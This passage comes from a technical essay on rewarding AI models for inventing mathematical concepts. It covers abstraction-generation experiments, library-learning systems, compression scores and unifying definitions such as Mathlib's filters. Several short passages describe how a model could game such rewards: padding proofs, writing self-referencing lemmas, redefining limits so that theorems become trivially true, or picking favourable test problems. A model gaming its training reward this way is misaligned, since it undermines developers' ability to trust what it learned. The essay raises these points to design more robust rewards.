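| Original model | 33.75% → 36.25% | 20.21% → 22.14% | 86.41% → 78.01% |
| Trained with DAPO | 37.92% → 34.90% | 21.67% → 21.88% | 86.41% → 81.99% |
| Trained with RLAD | 38.04% → 42.45% | 23.54% → 24.84% | 87.25% → 88.35% |

With the abstractions, the RLAD solver scored 4.4 points higher on AIME and just over one point higher on each of the other two sets. The other solvers did worse with abstractions in three of six cases. A concept's usefulness therefore depends partly on the solver using it, and training the solver can change that usefulness.

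Qu and colleagues claim an average improvement of 44% over DAPO on AIME 2025, but these scores don't support that. RLAD scores 42.45% with abstractions and DAPO scores 37.92% without them, a relative improvement of 12%. Using the best of the four abstractions for each problem gives 48.33%, which is 27% better than DAPO, but a user would need the answers to know which abstraction was best. This best-case score is 43% better than the original model's 33.75%, which is close to the claimed improvement but isn't a comparison with DAPO.

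Another experiment used 90 puzzles from ARC-AGI and a related set, in which the solver has to infer the rule that transforms coloured grids. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned an abstraction generator, starting from human annotations, and left the solver, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, unchanged:

| Attempts per puzzle | Solved without abstractions | Solved with abstractions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 18.0% |
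| 4 | 20.0% | 26.5% |
| 16 | 24.7% | 33.2% |

The gap grows from 4 to 8.5 points, so the abstractions do more than make the solver reliable on puzzles it would have solved within a few attempts anyway. The solver didn't change, so its own training can't explain the gain.

Abstractions can also help a solver they weren't trained with. The trained generator's abstractions raised o4-mini's accuracy on AIME from 80.4% to 85.8%, even though the generator was weaker than o4-mini. This makes it less likely that the generator and the solver it was trained with had merely developed a code that only they could use.

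### Hints and lasting concepts

RLAD rewards an abstraction for helping with the problem that prompted it. The generator gets no extra reward if the exponents also help with a hundred other problems about divisors. The method therefore rewards good hints, including those that contain nothing worth naming or keeping.

Training may even favour hints that require less thought. Qu and colleagues had a language model sort abstractions into warnings, promising starting points, structural shortcuts and procedures that a solver can follow step by step without further insight. The share of procedures rose notably during training. One would expect this when the reward depends on the solver's success, since a complete procedure leaves the solver less to get wrong.

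They also tried training a single model to write both abstractions and solutions. It quickly lost the ability to propose abstractions, which suggests that the skill needs its own reward or some other protection during training.

One of their experiments came closer to testing lasting concepts. For each of 37 tasks outside mathematics, such as classifying legal texts or predicting whether a bank note is genuine, o4-mini wrote ten abstractions, and GPT-4o-mini used each one on the task's whole test set. Average accuracy rose from 50% to 68%. It reached 80% with the best abstraction for each task, but the researchers chose that abstraction by its test score, so the figure is too high. On a few tasks the average abstraction lowered accuracy, for example from 65% to 38% when predicting whether water is safe to drink. The experiment measured reuse within a task, but no model received a reward for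 writing reusable abstractions.

A developer could turn the RLAD reward into a reward for concepts by having the generator write one abstraction after seeing several problems, then scoring that abstraction on related problems with different answers. Using different answers would also guard against answer leaks.

### Rewarding closeness to a known abstraction

Comparing an abstraction with a reference takes much less computation than measuring its usefulness. *AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) used such a comparison for school-level word problems. It replaced the numbers in each problem with symbols such as in0 and in1 and trained models to solve the symbolic version. An equation solver then put the numbers back and calculated the answer.

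A larger model wrote the reference abstractions, and the researchers kept those that led to the right answer. The models in training received one reward for a correct final answer and another for similarity to the reference:

r = r_max × (1 − edit distance / length of the longer abstraction)

The edit distance is the number of symbols that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one abstraction into the other. Suppose the reference is "out0 = in0 + in1", which has five symbols. A model that writes a minus sign instead of the plus has one symbol wrong and gets 80% of the maximum for similarity. A model that writes the equivalent "out0 = in1 + in0" has two symbols in different places and gets only 60%, though it also earns the reward for the correct answer.

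With this method, the tested models lost almost no accuracy when the numbers in familiar problems changed, and irrelevant information did less harm. But a reference, like an answer key, is limited as a way to find new concepts because someone must already have the abstraction. An abstraction better than the reference would lose similarity points for being different.

In *AR²* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one model disguises a programming problem in a long story or in the language of another field, and a second model has to solve it. The original tests still apply, so training can reward the second model for correct code without comparing abstractions. This trains the second model to recognize a familiar problem in a new form, which is useful for reformulating, but the underlying problem is always one that somebody has already stated.

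### Libraries that nobody reused

A concept can help with later problems only if the solver can find it again, so several systems store their lemmas or functions in a library. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system in which one component breaks a theorem into lemmas, retrieves similar ones from the library and writes a proof. Another component rewrites stored lemmas to make them more general and tries to prove lemmas the first requested. The Isabelle proof checker accepts or rejects the results.

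The system stored more than 20,000 lemmas and raised the best success rate on the test half of miniF2F, a set of competition problems, from 45.5% to 50.0%. In a separate comparison, adding the growing library raised the success rate from 47.1% to 50.4%. *TroVE* (2024) describes a similar approach for Python functions and reports simpler, more accurate solutions, which people also checked 31% faster.

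Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked whether the systems used their libraries. In LEGO-Prover's published logs, only 1,233 lemmas appeared in the prompts for the final, successful proofs. Of these, one appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. A search by lemma name, which allows for small changes to the text, found only six cases of reuse.

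Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran TroVE because its logs were unavailable. It learned 15 functions, but across 3,201 test questions, correct solutions reused only two of them, a total of three times. One function checks whether a number is prime, and the other checks whether it is a perfect square. When they prevented TroVE from importing functions and gave it the same number of attempts, its accuracy on number theory rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. They attribute the original gains mainly to making several attempts and choosing the most common answer.

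A lemma might still help as an example that the model adapts. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this by measuring how much of each lemma's text appeared in the solutions. Lemmas that LEGO-Prover retrieved resembled the solution to one problem more than other lemmas did, so the model was using them. But they were no more likely than other lemmas to resemble the solutions to two different problems.

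The same paper compares LEGO-Prover with a simpler method that asks a model to turn an ordinary proof into a formal one. On a fifth of the test set, using GPT-4o and 50 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of the problems and the simpler method solved 23.1%. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation. When both methods used the same amount of computation, LEGO-Prover's rate fell to 23.8%, and its advantage was within the variation between runs.

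A fair measure of usefulness must therefore also give the solver without the concept as much extra computing power as the other solver used to create, store and retrieve it. A library of concepts may still be worthwhile if the computing power used to build it is spread over enough later problems.

These failures don't prove that models can't form reusable concepts. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions in TroVE's test set are too varied for new functions to help, and that standard Python libraries already contain most of what the questions have in common. Neither system's language model was trained to write reusable tools. The researchers suggest trying reinforcement learning for this, possibly with a reward for compression.

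### Later libraries that helped

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found much more reuse in *DreamProver*. Xujie Si, a co-author of both critiques, also worked on this system. DreamProver alternates between proving training theorems and improving its library. To improve the library, it groups similar lemmas, writes more general ones for each group and removes near-duplicates. When the library is full, it removes the lemmas it has used least, which keeps the total below 100.

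On theorems it hadn't seen, it used 58% of its lemmas on average, and they contributed to 71% of the theorems it proved. The amount of repeated use varied by subject:

| Subject | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used | Total uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 |

In number theory and combinatorics, most of the lemmas used must have appeared only once in the test proofs. Even a single use is transfer, since the lemmas came from other theorems. But only the inequality lemmas were used nearly as widely as one would want a concept to be.

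Zhang and colleagues also measured how many of 154 inequality problems the system solved. The full system solved 104 and a version without a library solved 55, so the library raised the success rate by about 32 percentage points. Without repeated refinement the system solved 76, and with neither refinement nor grouping it solved only 53, so a large library of narrow lemmas can be no better than none.

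*ProofEvolve* (2026) measures the effect of keeping earlier results. On artificial theorems built from lemmas in earlier ones, the system proved 19.8% when it kept a growing library of results and 7.3% when it started each theorem with an empty library. This shows that the system can reuse lemmas on problems designed for reuse, but not how often it could do so on ordinary problems.

*VeriBase* (2026) found that models reuse earlier results in software verification, where a model writes a program and proves that it is correct. Of 661 successful combinations of a task and a model, 173 explicitly used theorems from earlier tasks. In one case, the system defined the maximum of a list and proved two theorems about it for a task about the number of people in a waiting room. GLM 5.2 later used all three to solve a different problem, about overlapping intervals, in 213 seconds. Without the library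 of earlier definitions and theorems, it ran out of time.

Models don't reliably produce such help without feedback. *SkillsBench* had agents write their own skills before attempting the tasks, and three leading systems then did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills. *Skill∞* (2026) used the same benchmark but revised the skills after test runs, and they eventually outperformed human-curated ones. It accepted a correction only if a new run made progress on the failure being corrected. Measured usefulness can therefore guide revision, though this result doesn't show that training models on measured usefulness would improve their first attempts at writing skills.

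*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) describes an agent trained on chains of similar tasks, which saves skills for reuse as it works. The reward is the verifier's score plus a bonus for creating and using good skills, so the agent can be rewarded for work that helps on a later task. This resembles the earlier example in which a definition and the problems it helped with belonged to one episode.

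### Who chooses the later problems

In that training method, developers choose tasks similar enough for skills to carry over, and their choice largely determines which concepts score well. Suppose they test the chessboard colouring by removing two random squares from each board. The missing squares have the same colour about 49% of the time, and the colouring then shows that no domino covering exists. On the other boards, 31 squares of each colour remain, so counting them doesn't show whether a covering exists. The colouring argument would earn no credit on a test set made up only of those boards.

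Using a random sample of all mathematics would reduce the developer's influence but make useful concepts very hard to detect. If the colouring adds 50 points on one problem in a thousand and nothing on the rest, its average gain is 0.05 points. Detecting this as reliably as the two-point gain would take 1,600 times as many attempts, or about 16 million under each condition. Developers could instead limit the test to problems for which a search program retrieves the concept, but they would then miss problems where the connection is not obvious, which may be where the concept is most valuable.

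The model shouldn't choose the problems either, because it could pick ones that suit its concept. A separate developer or model could choose them from several fields, after the concept is fixed and without seeing it. That would prevent deliberate matching, but the concept would earn no reward for helping with kinds of problems that the developer or model left out.

### How long to wait and how to divide the credit

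The usefulness of some concepts, such as the function, becomes clear only after years. A developer who waits can count more uses, but the reward then comes too late to guide much of the model's training. Later use is also an imperfect measure of importance, and adds little to predictions of which results mathematicians single out.

The solver may learn the colouring during training and then use it even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The concept's measured usefulness then falls to zero because the solver already knows it. Keeping an old solver for comparison avoids this, but the old solver may lack other ideas needed to use a later concept.

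Concepts can also be useful only in combination. Suppose a solver succeeds on 20% of boards, and neither the definition of colour nor the lemma that every domino covers one square of each colour helps by itself. With both, it succeeds on 70%. Removing either one lowers the success rate by 50 points, so a reward based on removal would give them 100 points in total for a gain of 50. A reward based on adding either one to an empty library would give it nothing.

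The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages a concept's contribution over every order in which the concepts could be added. Here it gives each concept 25 points. Computing it exactly requires enough attempts with each combination of concepts to measure that combination's success rate, and 20 concepts have more than a million combinations. Developers can instead estimate the value from a sample of orders, but the estimate is noisier.

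Duplicate definitions cause another problem. If two models submit the same useful definition, removing one copy changes nothing, so a reward based on removal gives both models zero. The Shapley value splits the 50 points equally, but a model that submits a second copy raises its share from 25 points to 33. Removing duplicates, as DreamProver does, helps only if a program can recognize that two definitions are the same even when they are worded differently.

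### Questions that need the concept

The test problems must exist before the comparison begins, so a concept that mainly leads to new questions scores nothing on them. But if those new questions are added to the test set, a useless concept could score well on questions that exist only because of it. The "stripe" of a chessboard square, for example, is a useless concept that depends only on whether the square's row number is even or odd. A model could define stripes and then ask how many squares lie in the even stripe. A solver with the definition would easily answer 32, while one without it wouldn't understand the question, so the definition could gain close to 100 points.

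Developers could write out the definition wherever the concept's name appears in a question, so that both solvers have it. The comparison would then measure how much the name and any theorems about the concept help, but the concept would earn no credit for having led to the question.

Gomory's question avoids this difficulty because anyone can ask which two squares may be missing without mentioning colours, which are needed only for the answer. A developer could add questions like this to the test set and measure how much the colouring helps. But someone would still have to decide which questions are worth adding, and they couldn't decide that from the solver's success rate.

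## Rewarding a concept for how much it compresses

A developer who measures a concept's usefulness has to choose later problems and have a solver attempt each one many times. Rewarding a concept for shortening existing statements and proofs avoids both steps, because a program only has to count symbols.

The principle of *minimum description length* (MDL) turns this idea into a score. Definitions take up space too, so the quantity to minimize is

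length of the definitions + length of the text that uses them

Suppose a pattern of 12 symbols occurs 30 times in a collection of proofs. Written out each time, it takes 360 symbols. A one-symbol name shortens the 30 occurrences to 30 symbols, and the definition adds 13, one for the name and 12 for the pattern. The total falls to 43. If the pattern occurs only once, naming it costs more than it saves:

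| Occurrences | Symbols without a name | Symbols with a name | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 14 | −2 |
| 2 | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| 30 | 360 | 43 | 317 |

*Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) reviews a result from learning theory that a learner able to describe its data in fewer bits provably generalizes better. If two theories explain the data equally well and one takes ten fewer bits to describe, Bayesian inference gives it about a thousand (2¹⁰) times the weight. But these results concern theories that predict observations, and a mathematical definition doesn't predict anything by itself.

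Boilerplate passes the MDL test as easily as insight does. A copyright notice at the top of a thousand files would earn a much larger reward than the colouring of the chessboard, which appears in only a few proofs. *REFACTOR-VLA* (2026) reports a similar result from robotics. Its compression algorithm searched 200 recorded episodes and found three abstractions in the language of the tasks but none in the data on the robot's movements. The largest of the three, which accounted for 55% of the saving, was the template "pick up X, place in basket". The template reflects how someone worded the instructions and doesn't help a robot grasp anything.

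In programming, people seem to prefer what MDL favours. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025), four judges compared pairs of rewritten programs for 19 problems, and MDL matched their preferences better than the other measures tested. The judges were also authors on the paper, but they didn't know the scores. Counting tokens also worked reasonably well, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer MDL, which is more elaborate.

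### DreamCoder and its successors

*DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that built its own library of concepts by compression. It wrote programs for tasks such as processing lists and drawing pictures, and repeated three steps:

1. While "awake", it searched for programs that solve the tasks, using its current library. A neural network suggested which components were likely to help.
2. In the first "sleep" phase, it looked for parts that the successful programs had in common. It added a part to the library if this reduced the total description length.
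3. In the second sleep phase, it trained the network to use the enlarged library. The training data, according to the review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), were "replays" of solved tasks and "dreams", which are new tasks made by randomly combining functions from the library.

According to *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026), the second step reduces L(library) + Σᵢ L(programᵢ | library), where L is a length and the sum covers all the solved tasks. This is the same total as in the 12-symbol example, with programs in place of proofs.

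A shorter program is also easier to find. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, estimate the time for a simple search as b^D, where b is the number of choices at each step and D is the number of steps. With ten choices and six steps, there are a million possibilities. If a new concept adds an eleventh choice but shortens the solution to three steps, there are only 11³ = 1,331. On a six-step problem where the concept doesn't help, the extra choice increases the possibilities to about 1.77 million. A library full of boilerplate would slow the search down, and DreamCoder used its network partly to limit this slowdown.

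Using compression to invent definitions is older than DreamCoder. In 2010 Vyskočil, Stanovský and Urban proposed new definitions by finding repeated parts in existing proofs. After DreamCoder, Stitch (2023) made the search for abstractions more efficient. It gives an abstraction A the score

U(A) = cost(P) − cost(A) − cost(P rewritten with A)

where P is the collection of programs. In the earlier example, the score is 360 − 13 − 30 = 317. Babble (2023) can find shared structure in programs that express the same thing differently, provided someone supplies the rules for which expressions are equivalent. LILO (2024) combined Stitch with a language model and also documented the abstractions it found. All these systems look for concepts in solutions that already exist, so a concept that nobody has used, even without a name, gives them nothing to compress.

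### Compressing mathematics that nobody has written yet

Bengio and Whitammer want to apply compression to all provable statements, including those nobody has proved. They suggest that a theorem is valuable if adding it to a small library makes many more provable statements derivable in at most k steps. For example, a general theorem based on the colouring argument would settle many boards in a few steps, whereas a search might take millions.

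A larger library lowers the reward. Otherwise a model could join a thousand theorems with "and" and present them as one powerful theorem. The combined theorem takes about as many bits as the thousand separate ones, so joining them gains nothing. An ugly variant of a known theorem also gains nothing if it is no shorter and doesn't make other proofs easier.

However, most provable statements are worthless. Barkeshli and colleagues give the example of repeatedly joining pairs of true statements with "and". Starting from ten statements, three rounds produce around 100 million. A plain count would make a theorem that leads to many such combinations look valuable. Developers would have to give more weight to statements worth proving, so they would again have to choose which statements those are. A related measure is how well a learner can guess which statements are provable. Bengio and Whitammer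 suggest testing this on statements held back from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, or on statements selected for their teaching value.

Their paper is an essay, and they test none of this. They concede that the full objective is impractical to compute, and propose rough substitutes such as counting how often later proofs use a theorem. They also observe that mathematicians often change the goal while trying to prove something, sometimes to a far more general result. They write that how to formalize this is an open question even in the wider literature on reinforcement learning. So their objective might reward a theorem that answers a better question, but it doesn't specify how a model would get from the old question to the new one.

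### Whether human mathematics is the compressible part

In March 2026, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression Is All You Need*, went further and argued that compressibility is what distinguishes the mathematics people value from the mass of other valid deductions. They use three measures for each definition or theorem in a formal library:

- The *wrapped length* is the number of tokens in its text as written, with all the other names in the library available.
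- The *unwrapped length* is the number of basic symbols after every name has been replaced by its definition, and every name in that definition by its own, down to the bottom.
- The *depth* is the greatest number of such replacements in a chain.

Their model case is the ordinary way of writing numbers. With only the symbol 1, writing a thousand takes a thousand symbols. Suppose we add names for 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and write a number by listing symbols that add up to it. Then 27 symbols are enough for every number up to 1,998, and nine more extend the range about tenfold, to 19,998.

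More names can shorten numbers further. Every whole number is a sum of at most four squares, so if every square had a name, four symbols would be enough to write any number. But the squares up to a million would need a thousand names, while the powers of ten above 1 in that range need only six and achieve most of the compression.

This works because order doesn't matter in addition. Two symbols, a and b, make 21 combinations of length 20 if only the number of each counts. If order matters, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, and a small set of names can't shorten most of them. Aksenov and colleagues prove that when symbols commute, meaning their order doesn't matter, a sparse set of names like the powers of ten extends the range exponentially. They also prove that when symbols don't commute, the range grows only in proportion to the number of symbols used, even if the number of names of each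 length grows as fast as any fixed power of that length. Faster growth is possible in this second case, they show, with a set of exponentially many names. A program checked these theorems in Lean.

Measurements on Mathlib suggest that proofs don't behave like the second case, even though the order of their symbols matters. In the version from October 2025, which has about 460,000 definitions, theorems and other elements, unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level of depth. The longest element expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic symbols, although Barkeshli and colleagues say its proof is about 600 lines long. Wrapped length hardly changes with depth, and its median stays between roughly 50 and 120 tokens.

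These figures show that Mathlib has many layers, but not that its concepts are good. If each definition mentions the one below it twice, unwrapped length doubles at every level and reaches about 2 × 10⁹⁰ symbols after 300 levels, even if the definitions are pointless. Mathlib also fits the theorems only partly. Unwrapped length grows exponentially with wrapped length too, which doesn't happen for the names in the powers-of-ten model. Aksenov and colleagues can explain this only by supposing that Mathlib mixes equivalents of powers of ten and of ordinary numbers, and they say that identifying the true set of names is an open problem.

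The claim that human mathematics is special remains a conjecture. Testing it would require measuring valid mathematics that people don't value, and Aksenov and colleagues measured only Mathlib. They argue instead from complexity theory that much of formal mathematics can't be compressed. For a typical logical formula with no solution, the shortest proof that it has none is believed to be exponentially long, whatever definitions one introduces. This is plausible for formulas without structure. But new variables can enormously shorten some proofs that a formula has no solution, as they do for the chessboard problem, so a formula may look incompressible only because nobody has found the right concept.

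### Scores for "taste" and "interest"

Aksenov and colleagues want to give AI agents a sense of which mathematics deserves attention. For an element with statement S and proof or other body B, they propose two scores:

- T₀ = (unwrapped length of S and B) / (wrapped length of S and B)
- I₀ = (wrapped length of B) / (wrapped length of S)

They call the first "taste". It measures *reductive compression*, which is how much the existing definitions shorten the element. The second, "interest", measures *deductive compression*, which is how long the proof is compared with the statement. Suppose a theorem has 20 tokens in its statement and 400 in its proof, and together they expand to 4.2 million basic symbols. Its T₀ is then 10,000 and its I₀ is 20.

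T₀ gives an element credit for the material it builds on. Mathlib's `infinitesimal_zero` is a special case of a more complex statement. It takes eight tokens and expands to 3.6 × 10³¹ symbols, so its T₀ is about 4.5 × 10³⁰. An agent rewarded for T₀ could earn even more by restating the library's deepest theorem in a few words. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that the score might push an agent towards abstraction for its own sake, but they suggest it only as one part of a sense of direction. Stitch's score is a more suitable reward for new concepts because it counts how much a concept shortens everything else.

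I₀ has different weaknesses. It is zero for elements without a body, including the declarations that introduce many new mathematical structures, so it can't reward some of the most important concepts. It also depends on how an author arranges a proof. A 10,000-token proof of a 20-token statement has an I₀ of 500. If the author moves most of the proof into reusable lemmas, leaving 50 tokens, I₀ falls to 2.5. A model could raise its score by leaving out the lemmas or padding the proof.

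Barkeshli and colleagues define a similar ratio, which they call efficiency, using the least complex proof that exists. Padding would then make no difference, but no program can calculate the minimum over all possible proofs. Even an exact calculation would favour some theorems of little interest. Aksenov and colleagues give the example of theorems stating that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. Any proof of such a theorem needs at least about √k symbols, but the theorem itself can be stated briefly when k is an enormous number with a very short description. There is one such theorem for every k, and few people would find each of them interesting.

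The proposed correction resembles PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. It models a reader who moves around the library at random. With probability α, the reader follows a reference from the current element to one that it uses. Otherwise the reader jumps to any element, with probability proportional to a weighted average of T₀ and I₀. An element's new score, I₁, is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run. This favours concepts that other valuable results depend on, such as Mathlib's filters, which unite many theorems about limits.

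Aksenov and colleagues leave the calculation to future work. T₀ can exceed 10⁴⁷ for a seven-token abbreviation, so nearly all jumps would go to a handful of elements unless the developer used something like the logarithm of the score. A model could also write hundreds of lemmas that refer to its own concept, just as website owners create pages to link to their own sites.

### How the language and the corpus change the score

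How much a concept compresses depends on what the language can already express. McCarthy's definition of a square's colour is short in a language with addition and remainders, but it saves nothing in a language that already has a word for colour. Switching between general-purpose languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, but that amount may exceed the saving from any single concept. Proof length can vary much more. Barkeshli and colleagues point to pairs of formal systems where the length of a translated proof can grow faster than any computable function of the original's length.

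Developers could measure length by how well a language model predicts the text, which would remove much of the reward for naming boilerplate. A symbol to which the model gives probability p then takes −log₂ p bits. Suppose that after the first symbol of a 12-symbol piece of boilerplate, the model gives each of the other 11 a probability of 99%. Those 11 symbols take 0.16 bits in total, so naming the pattern saves less than five bits over 30 occurrences, while choosing a name from 64 equally likely symbols alone takes six. But a concept would also save little if the model could already predict the text it replaces, just as a concept's measured usefulness disappears once the solver has learned it.

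The choice of corpus matters as much. The same 12-symbol pattern saves 317 symbols in one collection and adds two to another. A new field has no corpus, and its first definitions may appear in only one or two proofs. MDL would reject many of them just when they could most influence the field.

One remedy is to estimate how much a concept will compress future work. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this. Sixty participants built a series of geometric patterns and could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" for later. For half of them, each pattern extended an earlier one. A DreamCoder-style program, which chooses helpers by compressing past solutions, picked helpers for this series that worked nearly as well as those chosen with knowledge of the whole series. For the other half, the patterns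 came in groups of four, and the patterns in each group shared a hidden part. The helpers these participants saved most often compressed the whole series better than those chosen by the DreamCoder-style program or by GPT-5.2.

The researchers designed the second series to reward looking ahead, and they pooled the most popular helpers, so the result may not describe any one person. It still shows that compressing past tasks can miss concepts that people find. But rewarding a concept for compressing future tasks requires a forecast of those tasks, and Hernandez Cano and colleagues didn't build a program that makes one.

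They also prove that finding the best single helper is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof uses a very simple setting in which each program is a row of symbols and a helper fixes the symbols at certain positions. The helper's score is the number of fixed positions multiplied by the number of programs that match. Fixing more positions saves more per match but leaves fewer matches. With 100 positions, there are about 10³⁰ possible helpers.

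This is less of an obstacle to training than it seems, because the model does the searching and reinforcement learning needs only a score for each helper it proposes. In this setting, a program can compute that score in one pass through the collection. But because of the hardness result, a developer usually couldn't tell how far the model's best concept was from the best possible one.

A more serious problem is that the best reformulations replace the old proof rather than abbreviate it. A record of someone trying dominoes on the chessboard contains many repeated patterns, but naming them would never produce the colouring argument, because it isn't in the record. To credit the colouring, a developer would have to compare the shortest proof that uses it with the shortest proof that doesn't. Finding those proofs is generally impractical, so the developer would need a solver to look for short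 ones within a limited time. The reward would then depend on the solver's ability, and the developer would again need much of the computation involved in measuring usefulness.

### Training a model to compress

How to assign rewards for creating abstractions is an open research problem, according to Barkeshli and colleagues. DreamCoder's network learned to predict useful components of programs, while a separate procedure used compression to choose the library. Qu and colleagues did reward a language model for its abstractions, but they based the reward on the solver's success rather than compression.

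*ProofOptimizer* (2025) concerns training language models to simplify proofs without human demonstrations, and *LeanPolish* (2026) concerns training data for compressing Lean proofs. A model can shorten a proof without forming a new concept, by removing redundant steps or calling an existing lemma. Rewarding each proof separately for being short can discourage new concepts. Suppose the 12-symbol pattern occurs once in each of 30 proofs. Naming it would save 317 symbols over all 30, but it adds two symbols to any one proof that has to include the definition, so the model would learn not to name it.

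A developer could avoid this by having the model rewrite all 30 proofs in one episode and rewarding the total saving. To test whether the model's definitions are more than boilerplate, the developer could give them to one solver and give a second solver the same number of definitions chosen by a program like Stitch. Both solvers would then try to prove theorems from outside the collection, using the same computing power. If the first solver proved more of them, training on compression would have taught the model something that a search for repeated text had missed.

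## Rewarding a definition that unifies separate results

A reward for compression favors any definition that shortens the text, even one that only abbreviates boilerplate. Developers could instead reward only definitions that replace several existing ones. Programmers call this kind of replacement refactoring, or reorganizing code without changing what it does. In a formal library such as Mathlib, a proof checker can confirm that the reorganized mathematics still contains all the old results.

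The procedure would have five steps:

1. The model reads part of the library and proposes a general definition.
2. It proves that each old definition is equivalent to a special case of the new one.
3. It proves general theorems and derives the old theorems from them.
4. It deletes the definitions and proofs that have become redundant.
5. The proof checker goes through the whole library again, including every file that relies on the part that changed. If anything fails, the reward is zero.

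The developer has to keep the old definitions and theorems in a separate file that the model can't edit. Otherwise the model could redefine limits so that every function tends to every number. Many theorems about limits would then be trivially true, and the checker would accept them. With the separate file, the model would fail at step 2, because its definition isn't equivalent to the old one. The developer also has to reject new axioms and `sorry`, the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof.

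Passing these checks shows that the library has lost nothing. A model that only renames definitions would pass too, so the reward must also measure improvement.

### How filters unify limits

In calculus, x can approach a number from the left, from the right or from both sides, or it can go to positive or negative infinity. f(x) can approach its limit in the same five ways, so there are 25 definitions of a limit. Limits also compose. If f(x) tends to b as x tends to a, and g(y) tends to c as y tends to b, then g(f(x)) tends to c as x tends to a. Here x, f(x) and g(f(x)) can each behave in any of the five ways, so this theorem has 125 versions.

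The Lean community's *Topology*, a chapter of a textbook on Mathlib, adds the cases where x may not equal the number it approaches. This gives eight kinds of approach, 64 definitions and 512 versions of the theorem. On paper, mathematicians prove two or three versions and remark that the rest work "in the same way". A proof checker doesn't accept that remark, so someone has to state exactly what the versions have in common.

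Mathlib does this with filters, which come from Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who rewrote much of their subject in abstract terms. *Topology* suggests thinking of a filter as a collection of sets that count as sufficiently large. It has to meet three conditions:

- The set of all elements belongs to it.
- If a set belongs to it, so does every larger set that contains that set.
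- If two sets belong to it, so does their overlap.

For "x approaches 3", the filter consists of all sets that contain an open interval around 3. For "x grows without bound", it consists of all sets that contain every number beyond some point. One definition then covers every kind of limit:

f tends to the filter G along the filter F if, for every set V in G, the set of all x with f(x) in V belongs to F.

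For example, 1/x tends to 0 as x grows without bound. Any set V in the filter for 0 contains all numbers between −ε and ε, for some positive ε. Since 1/x lies in that interval whenever x is greater than 1/ε, the set of x for which 1/x is in V contains every number beyond 1/ε, so it belongs to the filter for x growing without bound.

The composition theorem now needs only one proof, which takes a single line in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Order.Filter.Tendsto*, a copy of the library's documentation and source code. If V is a set in the filter for c, then the set W of all y with g(y) in V belongs to the filter for b, because g has the limit c. Because f tends to the filter for b, the set of all x with f(x) in W belongs to the filter for a. These are exactly the x with g(f(x)) in V, which completes the proof.

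Recovering the old definitions takes almost as little work. The usual definition of a limit mentions only intervals, while the filter around 3 contains many other sets. Mathlib therefore describes each filter by a *basis* of simple sets, such as the intervals around 3, and a general theorem translates statements about filters into statements about their bases. With eight bases, this theorem recovers all 64 definitions.

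Filters also make it easier to see a mistake that's easy to miss when limits are only said to work "in the same way". Suppose f(x) is always 5, and g(y) is 1 when y is 5 and 0 otherwise. Then f(x) tends to 5, and g(y) tends to 0 as y approaches 5 without reaching it, but g(f(x)) is always 1. The general theorem doesn't apply because the limit of g uses a filter that excludes 5, while f(x) tends to 5 only under the filter that allows it.

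Mathlib's developers already follow something like step 2. According to the Lean community's *Maths in Lean*, they may use an unfamiliar definition if they prove it equivalent to the familiar one. Mathlib's definition of a compact set, for example, uses filters and looks strange to most mathematicians, but the library includes a proof that it matches the standard definition.

This rule doesn't settle every choice. Mathlib allows a filter that contains every set, including the empty set, and every function tends to every limit along it. Bourbaki excluded this filter. Including it simplifies other constructions, but theorems such as the uniqueness of limits then need an extra assumption to rule it out. Both versions recover the 64 old definitions, so the checks in the five steps can't show which is better.

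### Conjunctions and definitions by cases

Philosophers of science have tried to say what makes a unification genuine. Michael Friedman argued in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974) that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept. His main example was the kinetic theory of gases, which replaces separate laws about pressure, diffusion and heat capacity with the single assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics.

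One obvious way to cheat is to join unrelated laws with "and". Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim noted in 1948 that one can derive Kepler's laws of planetary motion from a statement that joins them to Boyle's law of gases in this way. The derivation is valid but explains nothing. Friedman counted such a statement as two facts, because we could have grounds for accepting either half without the other. Philip Kitcher objected in 1976 that Friedman's exact definition ruled out ordinary explanations that combine several independent laws.

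Kitcher's own account, in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) and a longer essay of 1989, counts patterns of argument instead of facts. Knowledge is unified when a few patterns yield many conclusions, provided the patterns are stringent, meaning they restrict what can fill their gaps. Without that condition, one pattern would explain any statement P: "God wants P to be the case; whatever God wants is the case; therefore P." Kitcher considered it a strength that his account also applies to mathematics.

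In a formal library, the easiest cheat is a definition by cases. A model could list the eight kinds of approach and define a limit as "if x approaches from the left and f(x) grows without bound, then this; if x approaches from the right, then that", and so on. The library would then have one definition and one composition theorem, just as it does with filters:

| Design | With eight kinds of approach | Extra work for a ninth kind |
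|---|---|---|
| Separate definitions | 64 definitions, 512 theorems | 17 definitions, 217 theorems |
| One definition by cases | 1 definition with 64 cases, 1 theorem with 512 | 17 cases in the definition, 217 in the proof |
| Filters | 8 filters, 1 definition, 1 theorem | 1 filter |

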